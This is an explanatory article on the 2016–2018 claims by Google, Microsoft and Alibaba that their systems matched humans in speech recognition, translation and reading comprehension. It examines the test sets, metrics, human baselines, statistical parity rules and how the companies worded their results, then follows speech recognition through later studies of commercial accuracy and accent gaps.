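# Company claims of human parity in speech recognition, translation and reading comprehension, 2016 to 2018

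## What a human-parity claim consists of

A human-parity claim is a statement that a machine performs a task as well as people who do the same task. Developers support it by giving a system and some people the same material, scoring both in the same way and comparing the scores. Between September 2016 and March 2018 Google, Microsoft and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba made four announcements of this kind, or close to it, about language:

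- September 2016: Google launched a translation system built on neural networks and reported that its quality approached that of human translators.
- October 2016: Microsoft reported that its speech recognition system transcribed telephone conversations with no more errors than professional transcribers.
- January 2018: Alibaba and Microsoft each reported a score above the human mark on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which tests reading comprehension with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.
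- March 2018: Microsoft reported that its Chinese-to-English translations of news sentences matched the quality of professional translators' work.

Google made the weakest claim. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) wrote that the system "approaches" the accuracy of average bilingual translators, and only on some of their test sets. Human translations still scored higher in all six translation directions tested on Google's own data.

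Any claim of human parity involves five choices: a task and a set of examples to represent it, a metric, a group of people to compare the system with, a rule for when two scores count as equal, and the company's wording of the result. Changing one of these choices can turn success into failure even if the system does not change.

### The task and the test set

Researchers evaluate a system on a test set, a fixed collection of examples, rather than on conversation or translation in general. The test sets behind the four announcements were narrow. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) used recordings from an evaluation that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2000. The Switchboard part consists of calls between strangers on a set topic, and the CallHome part consists of calls between friends and family. In *English Conversational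 Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) put the Switchboard part at 2.1 hours of audio from 40 speakers.

Google drew 500 sentences per translation direction from Wikipedia and news sites, and its own researchers described the sentences as relatively simplistic and isolated. Microsoft's news test set held about 2,000 sentences. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is much larger, with 107,785 questions on 536 articles, but every answer is a run of words in the paragraph the question is about, so a system has to find the answer but never has to compose one.

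A narrow claim is acceptable if the researchers are open about its limits. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the 2018 translation project, said on Microsoft's blog that the team wanted to know whether it could match a professional in the "best-case situation" for data and resources.

### The metrics

Speech researchers count errors. They line up the system's transcript with a reference, the human-made transcript that they treat as correct, and count the words that the system replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). Dividing by the number of words in the reference, N, gives the word error rate:

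WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference reads "I think we should leave now before it gets dark", which is ten words, and the system outputs "I think that we could leave now before gets dark". It has inserted "that", replaced "should" with "could" and dropped "it", so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. WER counts all three errors equally, though only replacing "should" with "could" changes what the speaker meant.

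The error count depends on the reference transcript and on conventions about which differences count as errors. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the Switchboard reference, then loosened the official treatment of contractions and of noises such as "uh-huh". These changes lowered the word error rate for the same output from an IBM research system from 4.63% to 2.30%. Microsoft's margin over its human transcribers on Switchboard in 2016 was 0.1 percentage points. Such corrections also lower the error rates of human transcripts, so the shift does not by itself overturn Microsoft's comparison, but it does suggest that a margin that small is weak evidence.

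Translation is harder to score, because two good translators will translate the same sentence differently. Automatic metrics such as BLEU measure how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) considered them nearly useless for work at or near human quality. Google had already encountered the problem when an extra round of training raised its English-to-French BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average mark from human raters fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

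Both companies therefore relied on bilingual raters. In Google's side-by-side rating, a rater sees competing translations of one sentence and scores each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). If the old system scores 3, 4 and 5 on three sentences, the new system 4, 5 and 5, and a human translator 5, 5 and 6, the averages are 4.00, 4.67 and 5.33. The new system has then closed 0.67 points of the 1.33-point gap between the old system and the human, or half of it.

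That ratio is what Google meant by a "reduction in translation errors". It came to roughly 60% or more on Google's main language pairs. The formula treats the human score as zero error, but human translations in Google's data averaged between 4.6 and 5.5 out of 6, so a system with a 100% reduction would still have scored below the maximum.

Microsoft used direct assessment. Here a rater sees the source sentence with a single translation and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveys the meaning. Some raters are stricter than others, so the researchers convert each mark to a z-score:

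z = (mark − that rater's average mark) / that rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's marks spread. If Rater A averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and Rater B averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, then a translation that gets 60 from A and 75 from B has z-scores of +1 and −1. These average to 0, so the translation is ordinary by the two raters' standards. Both companies asked raters to mark single sentences. Document-level evaluation, in which raters judge a text as a whole, became part of the debate later.

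SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that the system found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "the old customs house in Trieste" and the system answers "customs house", exact match is 0. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/5, so F1 is 0.8/1.4, or about 57%. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, so adding "customs house" as a second reference would raise both scores to 100%.

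The date when machines passed the human score depends on which of the two measures is used. Alibaba and Microsoft passed it on exact match in January 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of progress in the field, puts the F1 date eight months later, in September.

### The human baseline

The human baseline is the score that people get on the test, and it depends on who they are and how they work. Suppose a system makes 60 errors on a 1,000-word recording, a word error rate of 6%. If a professional transcriber makes 70 errors in one pass, the system makes fewer errors than a professional. If a colleague then listens again and corrects 20 of the transcriber's errors, the human error rate drops to 5% and the same system falls short of parity.

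The accuracy of commercial transcription can vary widely with price. Faria and colleagues bought transcripts of the Switchboard recordings from commercial services. One company's "verbatim" grade, at $2.75 a minute, had a word error rate of 4.33%, while its "first draft" grade, at $0.79 a minute, had a rate of 12.95%. Some of the difference may come from scoring, since the cheaper transcripts did not label the speakers, but most of it seems to come from omitted words, because about 97% of the words written down were correct in both grades.

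Human translations also vary in quality. Hassan and colleagues had raters score three human versions of the same news sentences. A new translation from a commercial vendor averaged 68.5, a version that people made by correcting Google Translate's output averaged 67.3, and the official reference translation averaged 62.1. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, statistically tied with the vendor's translation and ahead of the other two. The leading system of 2017, from the Chinese company Sogou, averaged 62.3, a statistical tie with the official reference. If Microsoft's researchers had used that reference as their baseline instead of a more demanding one, Sogou's older system would have qualified for human parity under their rule.

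To set SQuAD's human baseline, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question from paid online workers, at a recommended pace of 24 seconds a question. They treated the second answer as the "human" attempt and marked it against the others. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who pointed out that the exercise was meant to check the dataset's quality, not people's ability. *NewsQA* (2016), a paper introducing a rival dataset, used a different method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 0.807, compared with the 0.905 that Rajpurkar and colleagues measured, so whether a system scoring 0.85 surpasses humans depends on which baseline is used.

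Standards for reporting these details came late. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for developers who publish evaluations of their AI models, developers should report how many people made up the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any important difference between the human test and the machine's. Xiong and colleagues described their vendor's procedure in 2016 but did not say how many transcribers took part. Saon and colleagues, who re-measured the human error rate for IBM a few months later, reported using four transcribers and gave their native language, the basis for choosing them and the time they spent.

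### When two scores count as equal

The simplest rule is to compare the raw scores. Xiong and colleagues did this in 2016, reporting a word error rate on Switchboard of 5.8% for their system and 5.9% for the transcribers. They reported no test of statistical significance. The Switchboard part of the test has about 21,400 words, so the difference is about 21 words. The SQuAD leaderboard used the same rule. Alibaba's model scored 82.44, compared with a human score of 82.304. If the tenth of the articles that Stanford held back for testing contains about a tenth of the questions, the difference is around 15 questions.

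Hassan and colleagues formally defined parity as the point at which a system's scores show no statistically significant difference from those of human translations of the same test set. They added that parity does not mean the system is better than people or free of errors, and that the result may not carry over to other subjects or languages.

A well-known weakness of the rule is that a test can find "no significant difference" either because there is no gap or because the test is too small or too noisy to detect one. Suppose that human translations would average 70 out of 100 if raters could mark an unlimited number of them, that a machine's would average 66, and that individual marks have a standard deviation of 25. With 50 marks for each side, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 5 points either way, and only a difference of about 10 would count as significant.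 Such a test would detect the real 4-point gap roughly one time in eight, and the researchers could claim parity the other seven times. With 2,000 marks for each side, the test would almost always detect the gap.

The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Under Microsoft's definition, low power makes parity easier to claim, when it should make it harder. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) re-tested Microsoft's system and found a tie when raters judged whole documents. The paper does not count this as parity because the sample of documents was too small to reveal a difference.

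A claim of equality needs an equivalence test instead. Researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, say 2 points. They then have to show that the whole plausible range for the true difference lies within that margin in either direction. With 50 marks a side in the example above, the range extends about 10 points either way from the measured difference, so no result could pass. With 2,000 marks a side, it extends about 1.5 points, so a measured difference of 0.3 would pass. Microsoft set no such margin in either of its papers.

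The 2018 paper's test was fairly sensitive. Hassan and colleagues collected at least 1,827 marks per system, enough to separate their weakest entry, at 68.6, from the corrected machine translations, at 67.3. The test would very probably have detected a large gap in sentence-level marks between the system and the vendor's translators. The more serious doubts are about what the marks measured and whom the system was compared with.

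### The wording of the announcement

Stated in full, the March 2018 claim would be roughly that bilingual raters, marking a sample of newspaper sentences one at a time, gave the system's translations scores not significantly different from those of one vendor's translators. Microsoft's main post included part of this, referring to the translation of "sentences of news articles". A second post on the same day, Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), opened by describing a system that translates from Chinese to English with the same accuracy as a human, and named the news test set only further down.

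Microsoft dropped the qualifiers from its 2016 speech announcement in much the same way. It described a technology that recognises the words in a conversation "as well as a person does" without mentioning telephones or assigned topics in that sentence, although a later passage headed "Parity, not perfection" explained that both people and the machine still made errors. In January 2018 Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing said that machines had surpassed humans in reading comprehension, in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on the company's news site, Alizila. Fortune's title for the story, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), compared the machine with the reader.

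*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), a reassessment of Microsoft's translation result, criticizes "hyperbolic claims from large MT [machine translation] developers" and lists Google's among them. The criticism seems fair for the subtitle of Google's paper, "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation", but less so for its text. In the launch post, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (2016), Le and Schuster wrote that machine translation was "by no means solved" and that the system still made errors no human translator would make.

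### Judging a claim by what came after

A claim can be accurate about its test and still mislead anyone who takes it as a forecast. Three questions bring out the difference.

Researchers can check whether a parity result holds by measuring it again on the same test. This checks the baseline and the scoring without holding the system to more than its makers claimed. Microsoft's speech claim came into doubt within months, when Saon and colleagues measured a human error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, where Microsoft had found 5.9%. Microsoft adopted the lower figure as its target the following year.

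A human-parity result may not hold for other speakers, texts or questions. People who read that a machine transcribes or translates as well as a person will expect it to handle their own meetings and letters, but the companies often knew that it would not. Microsoft's speech researchers said they still had to work on background noise, several people talking at once and unfamiliar accents.

Announcements that sound alike can differ greatly in when the claimed quality reached products that people could use. Google's system was handling every Chinese-to-English request in its web and mobile apps on the day of the announcement, about 18 million translations a day. Microsoft said in its March 2018 post that its products did not yet include the new techniques. The version that scored highest with the raters combined the output of nine separate models, which takes a lot of computation for each sentence.

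## Microsoft's conversational speech claim of October 2016

On 18 October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. Researchers had used such calls as a benchmark since the 1990s and found them hard because people hesitate, correct themselves and break off when they talk freely. Neural networks had recently brought rapid progress. Saon and colleagues report that error rates on the Switchboard benchmark fell from 14% a few years earlier to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then Microsoft's 5.8%.

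### A research system made of many models

The system first ran the audio through several acoustic models, neural networks that estimate which speech sound is present in each hundredth of a second. Each acoustic model used a simple language model, which holds the probabilities of short word sequences, to produce up to 500 candidate transcripts of an utterance. Larger neural language models then re-ranked the candidates, some processing the words forwards and others backwards. Finally, the system lined up the candidates from all the acoustic models and took a weighted vote on each word.

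Xiong and colleagues used two types of acoustic model. Convolutional networks detect patterns within a window of sound, and recurrent networks carry information forward through the utterance. The researchers trained the models on about 2,000 hours of telephone calls and used up to nine of them in the final vote.

No single model matched the transcribers' word error rates. The best one, a fusion of two convolutional networks, had an error rate of 6.4% on Switchboard, compared with 5.9% for the transcribers, and 12.2% on CallHome, compared with 11.3%. Combining models by vote lowered the rates to 5.8% and 11.0%.

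Voting among many models suits a benchmark better than a product. The researchers timed three types of network used in the vote. On a graphics processor, these took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the recording to produce candidate transcripts, and the system had to repeat this work for every model. Models that process speech backwards also need the end of an utterance before they can help transcribe its beginning, so they are unsuitable for captions that have to appear word by word. Microsoft described the benefits for its assistant Cortana and its Xbox console as still to come.

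### How Microsoft measured human error

Until then, researchers had usually put the human error rate on this kind of speech at 4%. The figure came from a 1997 review by R. P. Lippmann, who attributed it to a "personal communication", so nobody could check who had transcribed what. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes speech recordings to researchers, published better-documented figures in 2010 for a different set of calls. Its transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words when they worked very carefully, and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) reports that the LDC classed 95% of the disagreements between careful transcripts as "judgment calls" over contractions, fast or difficult speech, and stumbles.

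Microsoft's researchers made their own measurement, on the recordings that they used to test the system:

1. Microsoft was already sending dozens of hours of audio a week to a large commercial transcription vendor. One week the researchers added the Switchboard and CallHome recordings to the batch without telling the vendor that they were a test.
2. The vendor received the same short segments as the system, each a sentence or part of a sentence from one side of a call.
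3. One transcriber typed out each segment from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected the text.
4. The researchers removed systematic differences in style between the vendor's text and the reference transcript, then scored the result with NIST's software.

The clean-up in the fourth step favored the transcribers. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), team members Stolcke and Droppo admit that they arrived at the rules partly by trial and error, and they call this "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf.

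Not telling the vendor about the comparison was a good idea, because transcribers who know they are competing with a machine may work harder than usual. Xiong and colleagues presented the result as the error rate of a trained professional doing industry-standard work, which the procedure is well suited to measure.

The short segments are more of a problem. They made the job easier by keeping the two speakers apart, but harder because the transcribers could not follow the exchange. Xiong and colleagues wrote that the system worked under the same condition. This was true of its language models, which treated each utterance separately, but its acoustic models also received a numerical summary of the speaker's voice, computed from that person's whole side of the call. In tests on early versions, adding this summary lowered one convolutional network's error rate on Switchboard from 11.1% to 10.0%.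 The system could adjust to a voice over an entire call, while the transcribers had to treat each segment on its own. Nobody measured how much the same help would have improved the transcribers' results, but the 1.1-point gain for one model is large compared with the final margin of 0.1 points.

### A margin of about 21 words

Microsoft's announcement was based on the first version of the paper, which gave the system an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, the same as the transcribers', and 11.1% on CallHome. According to a note in that version, the system made about a dozen fewer errors on Switchboard than the transcribers, a difference too small to show after rounding. The researchers then changed how they chose and weighted the models for the final vote, and the revised paper reports 5.8% and 11.0%. One of its tables, which breaks the errors down by type, still has the old totals.

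The final margin on Switchboard was about 21 words, or one extra human error for every six minutes of speech. Because 5.8% and 5.9% are rounded, the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about 40 words. On CallHome the margin was 0.3 points, or about 65 words out of 21,600.

One kind of mistake outweighed the whole Switchboard margin. The system wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" in 29 places where the speaker had hesitated with something like "uh", while the transcribers did this four times. "Uh-huh" encourages the other person to go on, whereas "uh" signals that the speaker wants to keep talking. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the training transcripts had labelled the two inconsistently.

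A margin this small is best read as a tie. Stolcke and Droppo later ran three significance tests on the two sets of transcripts and found no significant difference. That finding is consistent with parity but does not prove it, and it does not support the claim in the October 2016 paper's abstract that the system "edges past the human benchmark".

The transcribers and the system also made different kinds of error, though their totals were similar. On CallHome, the transcribers left out 6.5% of the words, replaced 4.1% and added 0.7%. The first version of the system left out 3.3%, replaced 6.5% and added 1.4%. Excluding omissions, the error rate was 4.8% for the transcribers and 7.9% for the system. On Switchboard, the corresponding rates were 3.3% and 4.0%.

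Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, analyzed the same transcripts and found that this pattern was statistically significant. On CallHome, the system was 80% more likely than the transcribers to mishear a content word, such as a noun or a verb. The transcribers mostly missed small words, especially conversational ones such as "uh-huh" and "um", of which they left out over 13%. Because a wrong noun is more likely to change the meaning than a missing "um", the vendor's CallHome transcripts were probably more useful than the system's, despite having the higher error rate.

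### What the company announced

The first sentence of Microsoft's post made a comparison to "a person", which was broader than anything the researchers had measured. The second sentence narrowed the comparison to professional transcriptionists, and a later one named the Switchboard task. Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, returned to the broader claim, saying "We've reached human parity".

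The "Parity, not perfection" passage described the system's error rate as "the same as you'd expect from a person hearing the same conversation". This misdescribes how the human error rate was measured. Microsoft's transcribers heard only isolated pieces of one side of a conversation, as the paper clearly states.

The post also left out CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, on which the system and the transcribers both got about one word in nine wrong. These calls are closer to what most people mean by a conversation than calls between strangers on a set topic, so a reader of the post would have underestimated the error rate for both the system and the transcribers.

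In October 2016, the researchers' own title began "Achieving Human Parity", and their abstract stated that the system had reached it. The journal version, *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017), was more cautious. Its abstract describes speech recognition as "approximating human parity", provided there is enough training data of the right kind. The paper also calls the vendor's error rate "one point on a continuum" of possible human effort. It adds that a human error rate is a rate of disagreement between two human transcripts, one of which serves as the standard because it is older and took more work.

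### IBM's measurement

The IBM researchers had reason to check the human error rate because they were competing on the same test. They thought 5.9% looked high next to the old estimate of 4%, and they hired Appen, IBM's usual transcription provider, to measure it again.

Three transcribers worked through the recordings independently, and a fourth, more senior one checked each transcript. All four learned the LDC's conventions for contractions, partial words and similar cases. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio, with three or four listenings, and the check took up to two hours more. Saon and colleagues published the error rates of all three transcribers, before and after the check. They appear here beside Microsoft's figures and the results of the two companies' systems:

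| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's transcriber 1, before / after check | 6.1% / 5.6% | 8.7% / 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before / after check | 5.3% / 5.1% | 6.9% / 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before / after check | 5.7% / 5.2% | 8.0% / 7.6% |
| Microsoft's vendor, after second pass | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

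IBM used the best checked transcript as its measure of human performance, with word error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard, though nobody had achieved it yet, and that it was "a distant dream" on CallHome.

The CallHome conclusion is much more secure than the Switchboard one. On Switchboard, Microsoft's system had a lower error rate than one of IBM's three transcribers and was within 0.1 points of another before their transcripts were checked, so a slightly different choice of human transcriber would have changed the conclusion. On CallHome, the system made about a quarter more errors than the weakest of the three did before checking.

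Most of the difference between the two companies' human scores on CallHome seems to come from omitted words. Microsoft's vendor left out "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20, 18 and 15 times. Some of these omissions may have been deliberate. A transcriber paid to produce readable text has little reason to type every "I" when a speaker stammers, whereas IBM's transcribers knew that the rules required it. Xiong and colleagues had also suggested that commercial pressure to work fast might explain the missing words. To the extent that such habits caused the omissions, the vendor's 11.3% error rate reflects what customers normally ask for as well as what people can hear.

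Saon and colleagues also criticized the test because 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appear in the training data, some of them in as many as eight conversations. An acoustic model can learn how a particular person talks, so a low error rate on familiar voices may not carry over to new ones. Almost all the training calls were also between strangers, as in Switchboard, so the systems had little training on the style of speech in CallHome. IBM believed this was why machines lost so much more accuracy than expert transcribers between Switchboard and CallHome.

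### Microsoft's reply

Stolcke and Droppo replied in 2017 that IBM had measured something different, although they did not dispute its figures and agreed that it had made the more thorough attempt to find the limits of human accuracy. IBM's vendor knew about the experiment, chose transcribers with good records and trained them in the conventions. The transcribers could listen to the whole conversation and get used to the voices and the topic. They also listened 12 to 18 times in total across three transcripts, including four to six times for the transcript that IBM used.

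Another objection was that IBM picked its best transcriber by looking at the scores on the test itself. This makes human transcribers look more accurate, because the best of three results usually owes something to luck. In IBM's table, the three checked transcripts have average error rates of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, so picking the best transcriber lowered the human error rates by about 0.2 and 0.6 points. IBM's human error rates were 0.8 and 4.5 points lower than Microsoft's, so the objection has some force on Switchboard but very little on CallHome.

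Stolcke and Droppo then asked how much human effort to allow, since a larger group of transcribers who could discuss their disagreements would do even better. The question is reasonable, but it weakens the original announcement. If human accuracy varies with effort, a system can match a given grade of transcription, but the claim that it matched "a person" has no definite meaning.

On IBM's concern about the overlap between training and test speakers, they compared the 36 familiar speakers with the four new ones. The system's average error rate was 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the new ones. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, showed nearly the same difference, with 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. This is good evidence against a large benefit from familiarity, but with only four new speakers, the comparison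 could easily have missed a moderate one.

The same analysis showed that the system and the transcribers tended to have trouble with the same speakers. The correlation between their error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion. The system had unusually high error rates for two CallHome speakers, 37.5% and 64.7%. Both shared one side of a call with someone who did most of the talking, and the system assumed that each side had only one speaker.

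Stolcke and Droppo also tested whether people could tell the human and machine transcripts apart. Over four days at a speech technology conference in 2017, they showed visitors to their stand the reference, human and machine versions of an utterance and asked them to pick out the human transcript. Every utterance contained at least one error. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which does not differ significantly from guessing.

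Most of the visitors knew something about speech processing, which makes the result more impressive. Still, the experiment was informal, as Stolcke and Droppo acknowledged, and with only 353 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 58%. The audio playback did not work, so the visitors had to judge by the text alone. They also saw only one utterance at a time. A tendency to miss or mishear words may not show in a single sentence, but it does over thousands of words, as it did in the later analysis by Mansfield and colleagues.

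### The 5.1% result of August 2017

On 20 August 2017, Microsoft announced that its system had matched IBM's stricter human baseline, a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard.

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the researchers added a new type of acoustic model, which combined convolutional and recurrent layers in one network, and language models that took account of everything both speakers had said so far. The conversation history gave the system some of the context that IBM's transcribers had and Microsoft's vendor did not. Its direct effect was small. In a test with a single language model, adding it lowered the error rate from 6.8% to 6.7%.

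The last tenth of a point came from a penalty on words like "uh-huh", which the 2016 system had produced too often. The penalty lowered the error rate on the test recordings from 5.2% to 5.1%. On the separate recordings the researchers used for development, the rounded figure stayed at 7.2%. They had found the problem by studying the system's errors on the same test recordings. They did not use those recordings to set the size of the penalty, so they were not tuning it directly to the test, but the test was no longer fully independent. The result does not depend on the penalty, since a conference version of the paper, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2018), does not list it among the steps and still reports 5.1%.

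Neither the post nor the August report gave a figure for CallHome, which the report left to future work. The conference version gave a figure of 9.8%. For that result, the researchers had added 25 hours of CallHome audio to the last stage of training and given it ten times its normal weight, which improved the individual acoustic models by about half a point on CallHome.

They noted that both results were below the human error rates Microsoft had measured earlier, 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The CallHome comparison is misleading. IBM's best transcriber had scored 6.8% on that test, so the system was 3 points behind, or about 650 words out of 21,600. The team knew IBM's figure, since both the journal paper and Stolcke and Droppo's reply quote it. Microsoft had adopted IBM's baseline for Switchboard, where its system could match it, but compared its CallHome result with its own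 older, easier baseline.

### Corrected transcripts and the original dispute

Both companies had scored people and machines against the same reference transcripts, and neither had corrected them. Faria and colleagues corrected them in 2022, and most of the changes concerned contractions. A script supplied with the test had turned every "I'm" into "I am", whichever the speaker had said. One effect was that some mistakes counted twice, since a transcriber who missed the single word "I'm" would be scored as missing two words.

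IBM's research system, which was newer than its 2017 system, started with an error rate of 4.63%. Updated lists of equivalent spellings reduced the rate to 4.39%, corrected transcripts reduced it to 2.72%, and looser scoring rules reduced it to 2.30%. The corrected transcripts therefore account for about seven tenths of the improvement, and the looser rules for less than a fifth.

Against the corrected transcripts, the two human services that supplied speaker-labelled text had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%. The system's comparable rate was 2.30%, since the 4.63% figure comes from the old scoring. The system therefore made about half as many errors as the paid professionals. It also had higher precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, at 98.1% against 97.5% for the best human service. Precision does not penalize omissions, so this lead did not depend on transcribers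 skipping small words. The linguist who corrected the reference could consult the human services' transcripts but not the machines', which if anything should have helped the humans.

Other conditions favored the machine. It received the audio already cut at the right places, while the human services worked from whole calls. IBM's researchers had also acknowledged that they adjusted some of the system's settings on the test set and that most of the test speakers were in its training data. Microsoft's commercial service, which received each side of the call as one uncut file, had an error rate of 4.50%, between those of the two human services. It cost 3.3 cents a minute, compared with $1.25 and $2.75 for the human services.

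The size of the correction matters more to the argument of 2016 and 2017 than the new record does. Correcting the reference transcript moved one system's score by 1.67 points, twice the gap between the two companies' human baselines on Switchboard. Many of the errors both companies counted may have been mismatches with a faulty transcript, and scores from the old reference cannot show who was ahead by a few tenths of a point.

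Faria and colleagues did not re-score the transcripts from 2016 and 2017, so nobody knows how IBM's careful transcribers would compare with Microsoft's system on the corrected reference. Mansfield and colleagues did a narrower check, re-scoring Microsoft's human and machine transcripts with their own clean-up rules. They could not reproduce the published error rates because Microsoft had not described its rules in enough detail. They got 7.0% for the vendor's transcribers and 6.9% for the system on Switchboard, and 14.0% and 12.9% on CallHome. These rates were at least a percentage point higher than the published ones, but the system still did at least as well as the transcribers.

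Microsoft's claim is thus well supported as a statement about one vendor's ordinary work, which machines soon surpassed on Switchboard. For careful transcription of CallHome, the evidence still favors IBM. The 2016 system's error rate there was 4.2 points higher than that of IBM's best transcriber, a difference of about 900 words. A corrected reference would probably lower both error rates.

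## Speech recognition in use since 2016

Microsoft's researchers did not expect their 2016 system to do as well outside the benchmark. The company's announcement listed the conditions they still had to work on: background noise, as at a party or in a car on the highway; telling several speakers apart in conversation; and voices of every age, accent and ability. In August 2017 Microsoft added distant microphones and languages with little training data to the list. The company considered clear telephone calls between two people solved and did not list them either time, but users of commercial speech recognition had to wait several years for that level of performance on those calls too.

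### Telephone calls and prepared speech

In 2020, the systems that businesses could buy were still far behind the research result. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, ran three commercial systems on 50 real call-center conversations about bookings, finance, insurance and telecommunications, which contained 2.2 hours of speech. Two professionals had transcribed the calls. The researchers also ran the systems on the Switchboard and CallHome recordings that Microsoft had used. The word error rates appear here beside those of Microsoft's transcribers:

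| | Switchboard | CallHome | Real calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Commercial system 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Commercial system 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% | – |

Even on Switchboard, the products made 1.7 to 2 times as many errors as the transcribers. Szymański and colleagues suggest two reasons. Research teams usually test on recordings already cut into utterances, whereas the products received five-minute stretches and had to detect the speech in them. The products also used general language models, while researchers fit theirs to the kind of conversation in the benchmark.

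For legal reasons, the researchers could not name the vendors or release the calls, so nobody can repeat the test or tell whether Microsoft's product was one of the three. But each system's error rate on the real calls was within 0.7 points of its rate on CallHome. CallHome was therefore a good guide to performance in a call center, unlike Switchboard, the only test in Microsoft's announcement.

The first good evidence that a product matched ordinary paid transcribers on Switchboard is a 2022 re-scoring by Faria and colleagues, which placed Microsoft's commercial service between two human services. Such a product therefore arrived no more than about six years after the 2016 parity claim.

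Error rates on prepared speech are now very low. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, covered 86 speech recognition systems on 27 March 2026. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a best average error rate of 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on long recordings. Much of the test material is audiobooks, talks and financial calls, and the scoring ignores filler words. In February 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured best error rates of 1.6% on speech addressed to voice agents, 1.7% on parliamentary speech and 4.1% on corporate earnings calls.

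These scores are reported without a human baseline, and developers can tune a system to a public test. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) gives the risk of such tuning as the reason for adding private recordings in May, including conversations and several accents. The company, which runs the leaderboard, still leaves them out of the default average.

### Accents and dialects

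The best-known test of accents and dialects is *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It ran systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, with recordings matched by age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups used identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the acoustic models rather than to differences in grammar. The models had apparently been trained on too little African American speech.

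In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied African American users' experiences of voice technology and found that its errors left them feeling "othered", an effect that error rates do not measure.

The gap has since narrowed, though no later test is directly comparable. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded 156 people with 14 English accents as they played the parts of call-center agents and customers. The recordings were new, so developers could not have trained on them. The researchers then tested 12 models that anyone can download. These are some of the error rates:

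| Accent | Average of 12 models | Model with the lowest overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

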